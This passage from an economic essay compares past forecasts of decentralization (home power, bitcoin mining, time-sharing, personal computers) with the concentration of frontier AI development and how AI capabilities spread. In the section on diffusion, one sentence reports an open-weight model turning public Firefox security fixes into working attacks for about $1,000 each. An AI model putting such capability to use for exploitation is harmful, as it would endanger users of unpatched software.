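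### What a mining majority can do

Bitcoin's defenders reply that large pools have much less power than their shares of mining suggest. Miners can switch to another pool in minutes. In June 2014 the pool GHash.io briefly had more than half of all mining power. Many miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40 percent. Cong, He and Li (2019), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, argue that pools formed to share risk need not undermine decentralization, partly because miners can spread their machines over several of them.

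Miners moved again in 2026. Binance's pool lost about 65 percent of its mining power between December 2025 and October 2026 and closed in November, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026). Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool are likely to gain from the closure, according to the same report. Binance's pool was also on the list of AntPool's apparent proxies, so miners who left it for AntPool may still be working on the same templates.

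Anyone can also verify the record by running the full software, which checks every block and rejects any that breaks the rules, regardless of how much work went into it. As Nakamoto pointed out, even an attacker with most of the mining power can't create coins from nothing or spend other people's. The faulty templates of 2025 would have failed this check, so a miner who solved one would have earned nothing.

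An attacker can try to take back its own recent payments by secretly building a longer chain without them. Nakamoto calculated how long a seller should wait to keep the risk of this below one in a thousand. Against an attacker with 10 percent of mining power, five blocks are enough, or about 50 minutes. Against 30 percent it takes 24 blocks, and against 45 percent it takes 340, or more than two days. An attacker with a majority is certain to succeed eventually. Nakamoto expected such an attacker to earn more by mining honestly, since fraud would damage the value of its own coins.

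Pools can also leave out payments they dislike, perhaps on a government's orders, but this only delays a payment if other pools are willing to include it. If pools with 57.7 percent of mining power ignored a payment, another pool would include it after 24 minutes on average. Even if the six largest groups all refused, it would take less than three hours. To block the payment permanently, a majority would have to reject other miners' blocks that contained it. Verification offers no protection against this, because it would break none of the rules that users' computers check.

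The best evidence that miners don't control the rules comes from 2017. That May, companies with more than 80 percent of mining power agreed to double the capacity of each block. Many users and developers refused to install the new software, and the organizers called off the change in November. If miners had gone ahead, they would have produced coins that those users' software rejected. The outcome depended on people who ran their own copies of the software and on exchanges, which had to decide which version to list as bitcoin. Customers who keep their coins on an exchange let it make that choice for them.

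## What the four cases share, and technologies that did spread out

The argument about AI depends on the four forecasts having failed for reasons that recur across technologies. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each of five possible causes contributed to keeping the infrastructure centralized or recentralizing it.

| Cause | Home power | Desktop manufacturing | Peer-to-peer networks | Cryptocurrency |
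|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Strong: solar farms make power far more cheaply than roofs | Strong for common objects, absent for one-offs | Weak for copying files, stronger for filtering spam | Strong up to a point: large miners get cheap power and new chips |
| Pooled demand | Strong: customers share plants and reserves | Strong: a home printer is nearly always idle | Weak: users had already paid for their computers | Moderate: pools even out miners' luck |
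| Need for an intermediary | Weak: panels work without one | Moderate: most owners need ready-made designs | Strong: users have to find files and each other | Strong: most people buy through an exchange |
| Convenience | Moderate: the utility handles repairs and dark weeks | Strong: shop goods need no assembly or finishing | Strong: streaming is instant | Strong: customers needn't guard a secret key |
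| Law or subsidy | Mixed: subsidies helped home power, and utilities fought them | Weak | Moderate: lawsuits closed Napster but not file sharing | Weak: China's 2021 mining ban moved miners abroad |

No cause is strong in all four cases. Economies of scale matter a great deal in three of them, but they can't explain why people gave up trading files, since anyone could copy a file at almost no cost. The need for an intermediary explains a lot about Napster and bitcoin exchanges but very little about solar panels.

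Convenience comes closest to being a shared cause, partly because the word is so broad. If whatever people choose counts as convenient, convenience explains nothing, so we need to say what trouble the user avoids, such as losing a key or sanding a printed part. High Scalability's *What do you believe now that you didn't five years ago?*, by a writer who once expected decentralization to win, concludes that consumers "simply do not care" about it. Even programmers don't always care. The programming tool Git gives everyone on a project a full copy of its history, yet most programmers came to rely on one company's website, GitHub, to exchange their work. Schrape thinks forecasters overlook this because they project the habits of early adopters onto everyone else. For example, some hobbyists enjoy running a mail server, but most people just want to send mail.

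The forecasters made similar mistakes, although their predictions failed for different reasons. Each correctly saw that technology was removing an obstacle to decentralization. Lovins saw that factories could mass-produce small generators, Bowyer that a printer could be cheap, and Nakamoto that a payment record didn't need a bank. But in each case another obstacle was enough to keep the infrastructure centralized. Cheap solar panels, for instance, couldn't supply power through a dark week in winter. A forecast of decentralization therefore has to show that no remaining obstacle is enough to prevent it, which is much harder than showing that one well-known obstacle is gone.

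In several cases the equipment spread but control did not. Australian households own their solar panels, but some states can order them switched off. Bitcoin miners own their machines but let a few pool operators choose which payments to include. BitTorrent is an exception because nobody controls who may exchange files with whom. It is still in use, but accounts for only a small share of internet traffic.

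### Grosch's law and the computer utility

If these causes are real, they should be weak or absent in technologies that did spread out. The personal computer is a hard test because experts in the 1960s expected economies of scale and pooled demand to centralize computing.

In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an early computer scientist, noted that one multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, while a big computer did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. He proposed a rule, quoted in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), that cutting the cost of a calculation to a tenth takes a machine with a hundred times the speed. The usual form of Grosch's law is

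computing power = constant × price².

Doubling the spending on a computer gives four times the power, so each calculation costs half as much. Suppose four departments of a company have $1 million each, enough for a machine with one unit of power. Buying separate machines would give them four units in total, while pooling the money for one $4 million machine would give them 16.

Kenneth Knight analyzed computers launched between 1944 and 1967 and found a relationship close to Grosch's law. But he assumed the relationship was the same every year, and The Shape of Code points out that individual years don't fit the law well. Managers believed the law anyway. *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King 1984) reports that until the late 1970s, writers on the subject agreed almost unanimously that centralization saved money.

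Several of them concluded that computing would follow electricity. Time-sharing, which MIT demonstrated in 1961, let many people use one computer at once by switching between their programs so fast that each seemed to have the machine to himself. Users typed at terminals connected by telephone line. Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, expected an "information utility" to serve homes, offices and shops this way. Much of his reasoning resembled Insull's. Nobody can store computation, so a supplier must own enough equipment for the busiest hour, and the equipment and its programs would need a lot of capital. He thought one or two giant firms would probably dominate the business unless the government made it a regulated monopoly.

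In *The Manager and the Moron* (1967), Drucker predicted that in 20 years a typical large company would be about as likely to have its own computer as its own steam-generating plant. General Electric, which sold time-sharing, made nearly the same comparison (quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*).

These forecasters had data as well as an analogy. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) studied nearly 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms. He used a survival test, which infers the efficient size of a plant from the sizes that do well in the market, and concluded that the best size might be larger than any computer then on sale. He recommended that public policy encourage firms to share large machines.

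Yet most computers in use were small, as Selwyn acknowledged. Firms wanted control of their own machines, converting programs was expensive, and sharing added costs. Greenberger had reported that supervising many users could raise the cost of computing to several times what a simple calculation implied. In the four-department example, a fourfold increase would cancel the big machine's whole advantage. Telephone charges raised the cost further, and according to History of Computer Communications, time-sharing lost money once terminals were more than a hundred miles from the computer.

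### What the microprocessor changed

A microprocessor puts a computer's whole central processor on one chip. Intel sold the first in 1971. Designing a chip is expensive but making another copy is cheap, so the cost per processor depends mainly on how many the maker sells. A $50 million design adds $50,000 to the cost of each processor if the maker sells a thousand, and $5 if it sells ten million. Computing still had economies of scale, but they now came from making many identical machines rather than larger ones, and small computers sold in far larger numbers than big ones.

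Lovins hoped for this change in generators. It went further in computing because buyers could plug in a personal computer without paying a crew to install it.

By the 1980s, researchers could no longer find the general advantage of size that Grosch had described. *Grosch's law re-revisited: CPU power and the cost of computation* (1985) found that the law seemed to hold among computers of the same class but not between classes, so a large mainframe might deliver more computing power per dollar than a small mainframe, but not more than a microcomputer. *Computer hardware performance* found no economies of scale even among mainframes and large minicomputers sold from 1981 to 1985. In 1987, *Economies of scale in computing* concluded that cost rose in proportion to power.

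Cheap hardware also weakened the case for pooled demand. Sharing a machine is worthwhile when

equipment cost saved per user > cost per user of connecting and sharing.

Suppose each user would leave a private machine idle 90 percent of the time, and sharing one instead would cost $5,000 per user over the machine's life for a terminal, a telephone line and the extra work. If the machine costs $50,000, sharing can save up to $45,000 per user, far more than the $5,000 it costs. If the machine costs $3,000, sharing can save at most $2,700, so it makes sense to let the private machine sit idle. In *The Computer Utility and the Community*, Fano (1967) noticed the trend that would weaken the case for sharing. Terminals and communications made up about 20 percent of the cost of running MIT's system, and he expected them eventually to cost more than the computing, though he still favored the computer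 utility.

People who ran time-sharing companies remember losing customers in stages. At the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing/Professional Services Workshop* (2009), Mike Wyman recalled that departments left first, to buy minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. Nick Rawlings blamed spreadsheets and word processors on personal computers, since nobody would pay even $5 an hour to connect for the same thing. At four hours a day for 250 working days, that comes to $5,000 a year, more than many personal computers cost. But Wyman's own firm, which sold access to financial databases, was still doing well. Its customers wanted information that the firm kept up to date for all of them, which personal computers did not provide.

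Cost was only part of the appeal. In many companies the finance department had run the only computer and put its own jobs first. By 1980 another department could buy a complete small system for less than $6,000, sometimes without top management knowing. King argues that disputes over efficiency were often really about who would control computing. A comparison of unit costs leaves out what people will pay to avoid asking permission.

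Control soon concentrated in software instead. King cites an estimate that hardware cost seven times as much as software in 1955, and a projection that software would cost nine times as much as hardware by 1985. Nearly all the cost of software is fixed, so the company with the most users can charge each of them the least. Users also wanted programs that could open their colleagues' files. By the 1990s, Microsoft's operating systems ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

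### The partial return of the utility

Nicholas Carr revived the electricity analogy in a 2005 article that predicted the end of corporate computing. Ten years later, on his blog Rough Type, he recalled that many large technology companies had considered the idea laughable, and judged that cloud computing had largely proved him right. Amazon began renting computers over the internet for 10 cents an hour in 2006. By 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60 percent of spending on such services.

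Grosch's law had not come back, but the internet had changed the other side of the inequality by making connecting cheap. A cloud data center uses microprocessors much like those in other computers, and The Shape of Code attributes its economies of scale to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines. A retailer that needs 100 servers in December and 10 in every other month uses 210 server-months a year, but would have to own 100 servers all year, or 1,200 server-months. Renting is cheaper even if each server-month costs five times as much as owning. A company with steady demand gains much less, and the software firm 37signals saved money by moving off Amazon's cloud onto its own servers in 2023.

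Billions of people still own a computer or a phone and do much of their work on it. Drucker's forecast was badly wrong for 1987 and about half right 20 years later. Phones are decentralized in location and ownership, but Apple decides which programs most iPhone owners can install.

### Washing machines and cars

Laundry moved from the factory to the home. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that commercial laundries peaked in the 1920s, when it had become possible to send all washing out of the home, and that the electric washing machine then drove them out of business. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2013) summarizes her account.

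Washing machines spread slowly into American homes. *"Forced selling", domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America* (Scott, 2020) describes large numbers of door-to-door salesmen who washed a family's clothes as a demonstration. The manufacturer Maytag expected one sale for every six demonstrations. A booklet for a rival brand claimed that machine washing cost much less than a laundry, but it left out repairs and wear on the machine. Early washers saved effort but not much time, because someone had to stand by and feed each item through a wringer, while a laundry took away nearly the whole chore. By 1940 fewer homes had a washer than an electric refrigerator, even though refrigerators cost more. Automatic machines that needed no attention became common only after the Second World War.

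A household washing machine has a very low load factor. At five one-hour loads a week, it runs 3 percent of the time. But if it costs $600 and lasts ten years, it handles 2,600 loads at 23 cents each before water, power and soap. A laundry can spread the cost of its machines over more loads, but that saves at most 23 cents a load. The laundry also has to pay for collection, delivery and staff, while the household does its own work unpaid.

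Private cars spread even though pooled demand should strongly favor buses and trains, since a car sits idle about 95 percent of the time and costs far more than a washing machine. Buses and trains do carry people cheaply where many travelers want the same route. Elsewhere, passengers have to walk and wait, and operators have to pay drivers, while car owners drive themselves for free. Sharing also saves less because commuters tend to travel at the same hours. Mass production let Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to less than $300 in the mid-1920s, and governments paid for most of the roads.

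Home generators lacked most of these advantages. Electricity is unusually easy to deliver. It arrives the instant someone flips a switch, so customers don't have to wait for it as they did for the laundry's van or the bus, and a lamp works just as well on the utility's power as on the household's own. Clean clothes can wait if the washer breaks, and an early personal computer was useful despite being much weaker than a mainframe, but a house without power for a week in January is in trouble. The owner of a generator has to pay for enough capacity to prevent that.

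None of the successes eliminated central suppliers. A washing machine needs water and electricity from utilities, and a few large companies make most of the world's cars. But the owner of either machine decides when to use it, which is more control than a Bluesky user has over Bluesky's servers.

### The selection objection

The four cases are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. People also overlook successful decentralizations, such as the shift from commercial laundries to home washing machines, because they no longer think of them as infrastructure.

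Forecasts of centralization have failed too. In Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the year 2000, public laundries do the washing and public kitchens do the cooking. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. The prediction of a computer utility was wrong for about 40 years. Someone who collected only these cases could argue just as confidently that infrastructure always spreads out.

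Four failures in four chosen cases are almost no evidence about the odds for a fifth. A fair count would include every forecast of centralization or decentralization made in a given period, and would fix in advance what counted as success. Schrape's history follows promises of decentralization from the 1960s to blockchains and explains their appeal, but it doesn't estimate how often they came true.

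The argument doesn't depend on how many forecasts of decentralization failed, because we can check each mechanism directly. Solar farms produce cheaper power than rooftop solar because they spread the cost of permits and labor over more panels, and this would be true even if every other decentralization had succeeded. Knowing the mechanism also helps us predict exceptions. If pooled demand keeps houses on the grid, a data center that runs day and night should benefit less from staying connected, and some data center operators have built their own power plants.

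This reply is persuasive, but the believers in the computer utility could have given it too, since they had a mechanism and had measured it. They mistakenly treated a relationship among the machines of one period as a law, when a new kind of machine could end it. There is also a risk of fitting the causes to the outcomes, because anyone with five causes to choose from can explain nearly any result afterward. The causes are most useful when they are measured again for each new technology and tracked over time.

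### Questions to ask about AI

The cases suggest five questions. They apply separately to training, possession of the weights and inference, because each may have a different answer.

1. Does cost keep falling with size? Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which were shrinking, with AI systems that keep growing. But a growing machine is not necessarily a cheaper one per unit of work. We need to know how cost changes with size, how far the advantage extends, and whether some equivalent of the microprocessor could reverse it.

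2. Does demand pool? Sharing saves most when the equipment is expensive, users are busy at different times and connecting them is cheap. The personal computer spread when hardware became cheap relative to connections, and the cloud grew when connections became cheap too.

3. Can the product be copied? Each kilowatt-hour and each comb takes new material or equipment to make, but a music file doesn't. Where copying is nearly free, an expensive original can still spread widely, and the economies of scale that protected its first producer don't prevent that.

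4. Is an adequate version enough? Most office workers never needed a mainframe, so a much weaker machine could replace it for them. Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed reward, so a machine that was good enough last year may earn nothing this year. The answer depends on whether users have a fixed task or are trying to outdo each other.

5. Who becomes the intermediary? Microsoft gained control of personal computing without making the computers, and exchanges hold millions of bitcoins without controlling the payment record. If AI models spread, the parties to watch are those that users would still depend on to find, run, check or update them.

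## Whether scale keeps frontier AI development in few hands

Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that training costs, the usual explanation for the small number of frontier developers, no longer fully account for it. The final training run has become a small part of a leading developer's spending, and finding out what to train may be the greater obstacle.

### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

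Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Meta and xAI also train large models and have very large stocks of chips.

Spending on compute has grown fast. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to $433 million in all of 2023, but to almost $10 billion in July through September 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

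Even so, these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, but both use many of their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts people see. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies. Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity, including an entire data center.

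The supply chain behind the chips is much more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and Amazon design their own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced ones outside China. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

| What is counted | Largest shares | Nakamoto coefficient |
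|---|---|---|
| Sellers of extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, all | 1 |
| Makers of advanced AI chips | TSMC, a large majority | 1 |
| Countries that received the chips since 2022 | United States, 72 percent | 1 |
| Owners of the chips | Google, about 25 percent | 3 or more |
| Users of the chips | Five developers, under half together | Probably 6 or more |

Even with a single chip maker, there could be many AI developers, since anyone can rent its chips. But Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and in a shortage, suppliers have good reason to favor customers who can commit billions of dollars years ahead.

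The users' row may also change quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's stock triples. Their share reaches about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. A Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most usable AI compute by 2028. Both projections assume that somebody keeps paying for the expansion, and spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

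### The final run and the experiments before it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Outside estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there adds that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan says only "most".

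We can estimate what such a run costs. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At $3 an hour, that comes to about $210 million, or 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Even if the largest models took three times as many operations, each would cost only about 6 percent of that spending. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford $210 million, so the price of the final run can't explain why so few of them have a frontier model.

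Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use a great deal of compute to find better algorithms. A researcher with a new idea trains small models with and without it, then repeats the comparison at larger sizes to see whether the advantage lasts. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes how the experiments that hold up go to the people planning the big runs, who want to reduce their uncertainty before committing the compute.

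Suppose each test costs 1 percent of a $210 million run and one idea in 20 works. Finding ten good ideas then takes 200 tests and $420 million, twice the cost of the run that uses them. A competitor who already knew the ten ideas could skip that expense. If the cost of experiments is what keeps development in few hands, it does so only while the results stay secret, whereas a high price for the final run would keep out even competitors who knew the results.

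Small developers can't always find the same ideas as large ones by running smaller tests, because some improvements are visible only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that could afford only the smaller run might reasonably discard the design.

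Research is also a fixed cost, so it takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026. A research program costing $10 billion a year would equal about 22 percent of that, but five times the revenue of a competitor that earned $2 billion. Microsoft had the same advantage in software.

Research skill is a separate advantage, and comparisons among the largest developers suggest that it matters a lot. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, yet it was offering researchers very large pay packages to help it catch up. Anthropic had only about 70 percent of OpenAI's data-center capacity, by OpenAI's estimate, but went on to set the capability record. However, skilled people can leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so skill alone is unlikely to keep the number of developers small.

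Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how skill and experiments combine:

rate of progress = constant × (research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research compute)⁰·⁴⁵.

In a model where AI progress depends on compute and researchers, a developer with ten times a competitor's compute and an equal research team progresses 2.8 times as fast. The competitor would need 6.6 times as many equally good researchers to keep up. The exponents that weight compute and researchers are rough, but the model illustrates why hiring a brilliant team is not enough if the team doesn't have enough chips.

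### AI that does AI research

Developers increasingly use their models to do this research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

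If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of research work that it leads, and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74 percent as long, which is 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what it does. In June, Anthropic judged in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals.

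According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. He argues that more productive researchers give a company reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once this effect is counted. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that its methods would be valuable to them.

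Using AI to speed up AI research could widen the leader's advantage even if every developer benefits equally. Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, six months behind. If models become twice as capable each year by some measure, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If using AI for research raises that to ten times a year, the same six-month lead becomes a factor of 3.2. The leader can also use its best model before anyone else has access to it. Anthropic had three unreleased models by November 2026, the last well above Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

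It isn't clear how far algorithmic progress can go without more chips. Davidson's test compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. If the ratio is high enough, progress sustains itself even with fixed hardware; otherwise it slows down. Past data may exaggerate the ratio because developers were also enlarging their training runs, which made some algorithms look better than they would have otherwise. Davidson thinks the exaggeration is probably small.

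Automated research makes compute more important relative to human skill. A developer that lacks good researchers could rent chips and run AI researchers on them, but a richer competitor could do the same on a larger scale.

### The meek models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that money will buy less and less advantage. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget. The argument starts from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Loss falls with the number of operations *C* used in training:

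loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵.

No amount of compute can bring a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the gap between the loss and 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Now suppose two developers each start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ operations. Every year, better chips give both of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. One developer keeps its budget at $1,000 while the other multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. After *t* years, the difference in loss is

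0.85 × (3.92⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ᵗ − 14⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ᵗ),

where 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 14 is that number times 3.57.

| Year | Large budget | Loss, $1,000 budget | Loss, large budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 1.939 | 1.773 | 0.166 |
| 9 | $94 million | 1.826 | 1.721 | 0.105 |
| 12 | $4.3 billion | 1.767 | 1.706 | 0.061 |

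The large developer's lead peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though by year 12 it is spending over four million times as much as the small developer. The lead shrinks because the large developer has less and less loss left to remove, while shared progress in chips and algorithms keeps helping the small one. Gundlach and colleagues set year 0 at 2017, so year 9 is 2026, when the large developer would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, close to Kaplan's figure.

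Measured in years, however, the large developer's lead grows in this model. In year 9, the small developer reaches the loss that the large one reached after 4.7 years, so it is 4.3 years behind. By year 12 it is 5.8 years behind. The gap in loss shrinks over the same period, so the argument depends on small differences in loss eventually ceasing to matter.

It also depends on everyone sharing the same algorithms. Anthropic's redactions show that they don't, and improvements that work best at large scale help a small developer less even after publication. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on later work by Gundlach and others, which found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a greater advantage over its predecessor at larger scales. If algorithms improved the small developer's efficiency by only 1.5 times a year, the difference in year 9 would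 be 0.28 instead of 0.105. The difference would still shrink eventually, but much later.

The formula also assumes that models keep learning to predict the same body of human text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal index scored them at 127 and 142.5, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than another reasoning model, o3, but scored 137 against 149. These comparisons are imperfect because the evaluation settings differed, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes, but they still show that loss can fail to reflect a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model covers such training. Reinforcement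 learning could help developers with less money, since a clever training method can make up for a weaker starting model, but it could also help richer developers, who can afford more of it.

Long tasks can magnify small differences in reliability between models. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, the first completes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time and the second 82 percent. On a 100-step task, the figures are 37 and 13 percent. This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task, so it exaggerates the difference for models that can notice and fix their errors. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their model, where a large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

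Competition is a harder problem for the argument. A company that wants its invoices sorted may be happy with a meek model forever, but one that trades against others or defends its network from attackers may need a model at least as good as its opponents'. Frontier developers are also in this position, because many customers will switch to a slightly better model.

The paper's evidence on training is inconclusive. It uses the number of weights as a rough proxy for training cost and finds that the gap between small and large models seems to be constant or growing. It has much better evidence of convergence when models are run at a fixed price. That evidence concerns how capabilities spread after someone has paid to develop them, so it gives good reason to expect cheap models to become adequate for many fixed tasks, but much less reason to expect more developers at the frontier.

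### If investment falls

Spending may not stay this high. Parekh (2026), in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*, reports that Google lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in October 2026 over its spending. Amazon, which rents chips to Anthropic and OpenAI, reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion.

A fall in investment would probably reduce the number of frontier developers at first. Developers that depend on outside money would have to cut their research or merge, while Google and Meta could keep funding theirs from advertising revenue if shareholders let them. Anthropic and OpenAI have large revenues, but they have made commitments that assume rapid growth.

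The longer-term effect could be the opposite. When Insull's holding companies collapsed in 1932, the power stations kept running, and the chips would outlast a bankrupt company too. If the glut pushed rents down to $1 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $70 million, and experiments would become proportionally cheaper. Newcomers would still need to know what to train, but they could hire researchers laid off by the failed developers.

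## How fast a given AI capability spreads

A few companies could stay at the frontier indefinitely and still be unable to keep what they develop to themselves. Suppose one company reaches a new level of ability every four months, and everyone else reaches each level eight months later. The company is always two levels ahead, but it has each level to itself for only eight months. Each level is a fixed capability, meaning a stated ability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, that stays the same while the frontier moves.

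Unlike a power station, a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy. The cost of research can therefore keep the frontier concentrated without stopping the spread of capabilities the leaders developed a year ago.

An older AI capability may be enough for what someone wants to do. For example, an attacker doesn't need a frontier model to exploit newly fixed security flaws in the Firefox browser. When programmers fix a flaw, the change appears in public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

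### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the fact that training gets cheaper in two ways. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. They combine the two as

performance = *a*(*h*(investment)),

where *h* converts dollars into operations and *a* converts operations into performance. As both functions improve, a given performance takes less money, so more parties can afford it. They call this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, including for the leaders, and this is the performance effect. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the largest developers were training much better ones.

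Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the algorithmic part improves. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation includes small and large models trained by the same recipe, which shows how much extra compute helps when the algorithms stay the same. They fitted

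capability = *k* × ln(operations) + *b*,

where *b* rises as algorithms improve. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train costs about $17 million a year later and $2.8 million after two years. A company with a budget of $10 million can afford it after 1.3 years, and a research group with $1 million after 2.6 years. If the company that developed the capability first still spends $100 million, it is far ahead by then, because that money buys a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that operations per dollar grow by a factor of 1.3 each year as chips get cheaper, which would lower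 the two-year cost further, to $1.6 million.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly saving in compute ranged from none to 50-fold, depending on which LLaMA generation they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and found a 16- to 60-fold yearly saving. Older work on models from 2012 to 2023 found a yearly saving of about threefold.

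| Yearly saving | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 16 times | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

The highest figures probably overstate how fast algorithms improve, because some of the models that first reached a given capability level were trained wastefully. Many researchers believe that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training, and a later developer saves money simply by not repeating the waste. That saving still affects how soon others can afford the capability.

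All these costs cover only the final training run and assume that the follower knows the current methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders often don't share their methods and have also increased their spending faster than anyone else. Both practices widen the lead. The lead shrinks again on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs have done this with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate one would add little value.

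### Measured lags

Most people who get a capability do so by downloading a model rather than training one, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a more direct measure of how fast capabilities spread.

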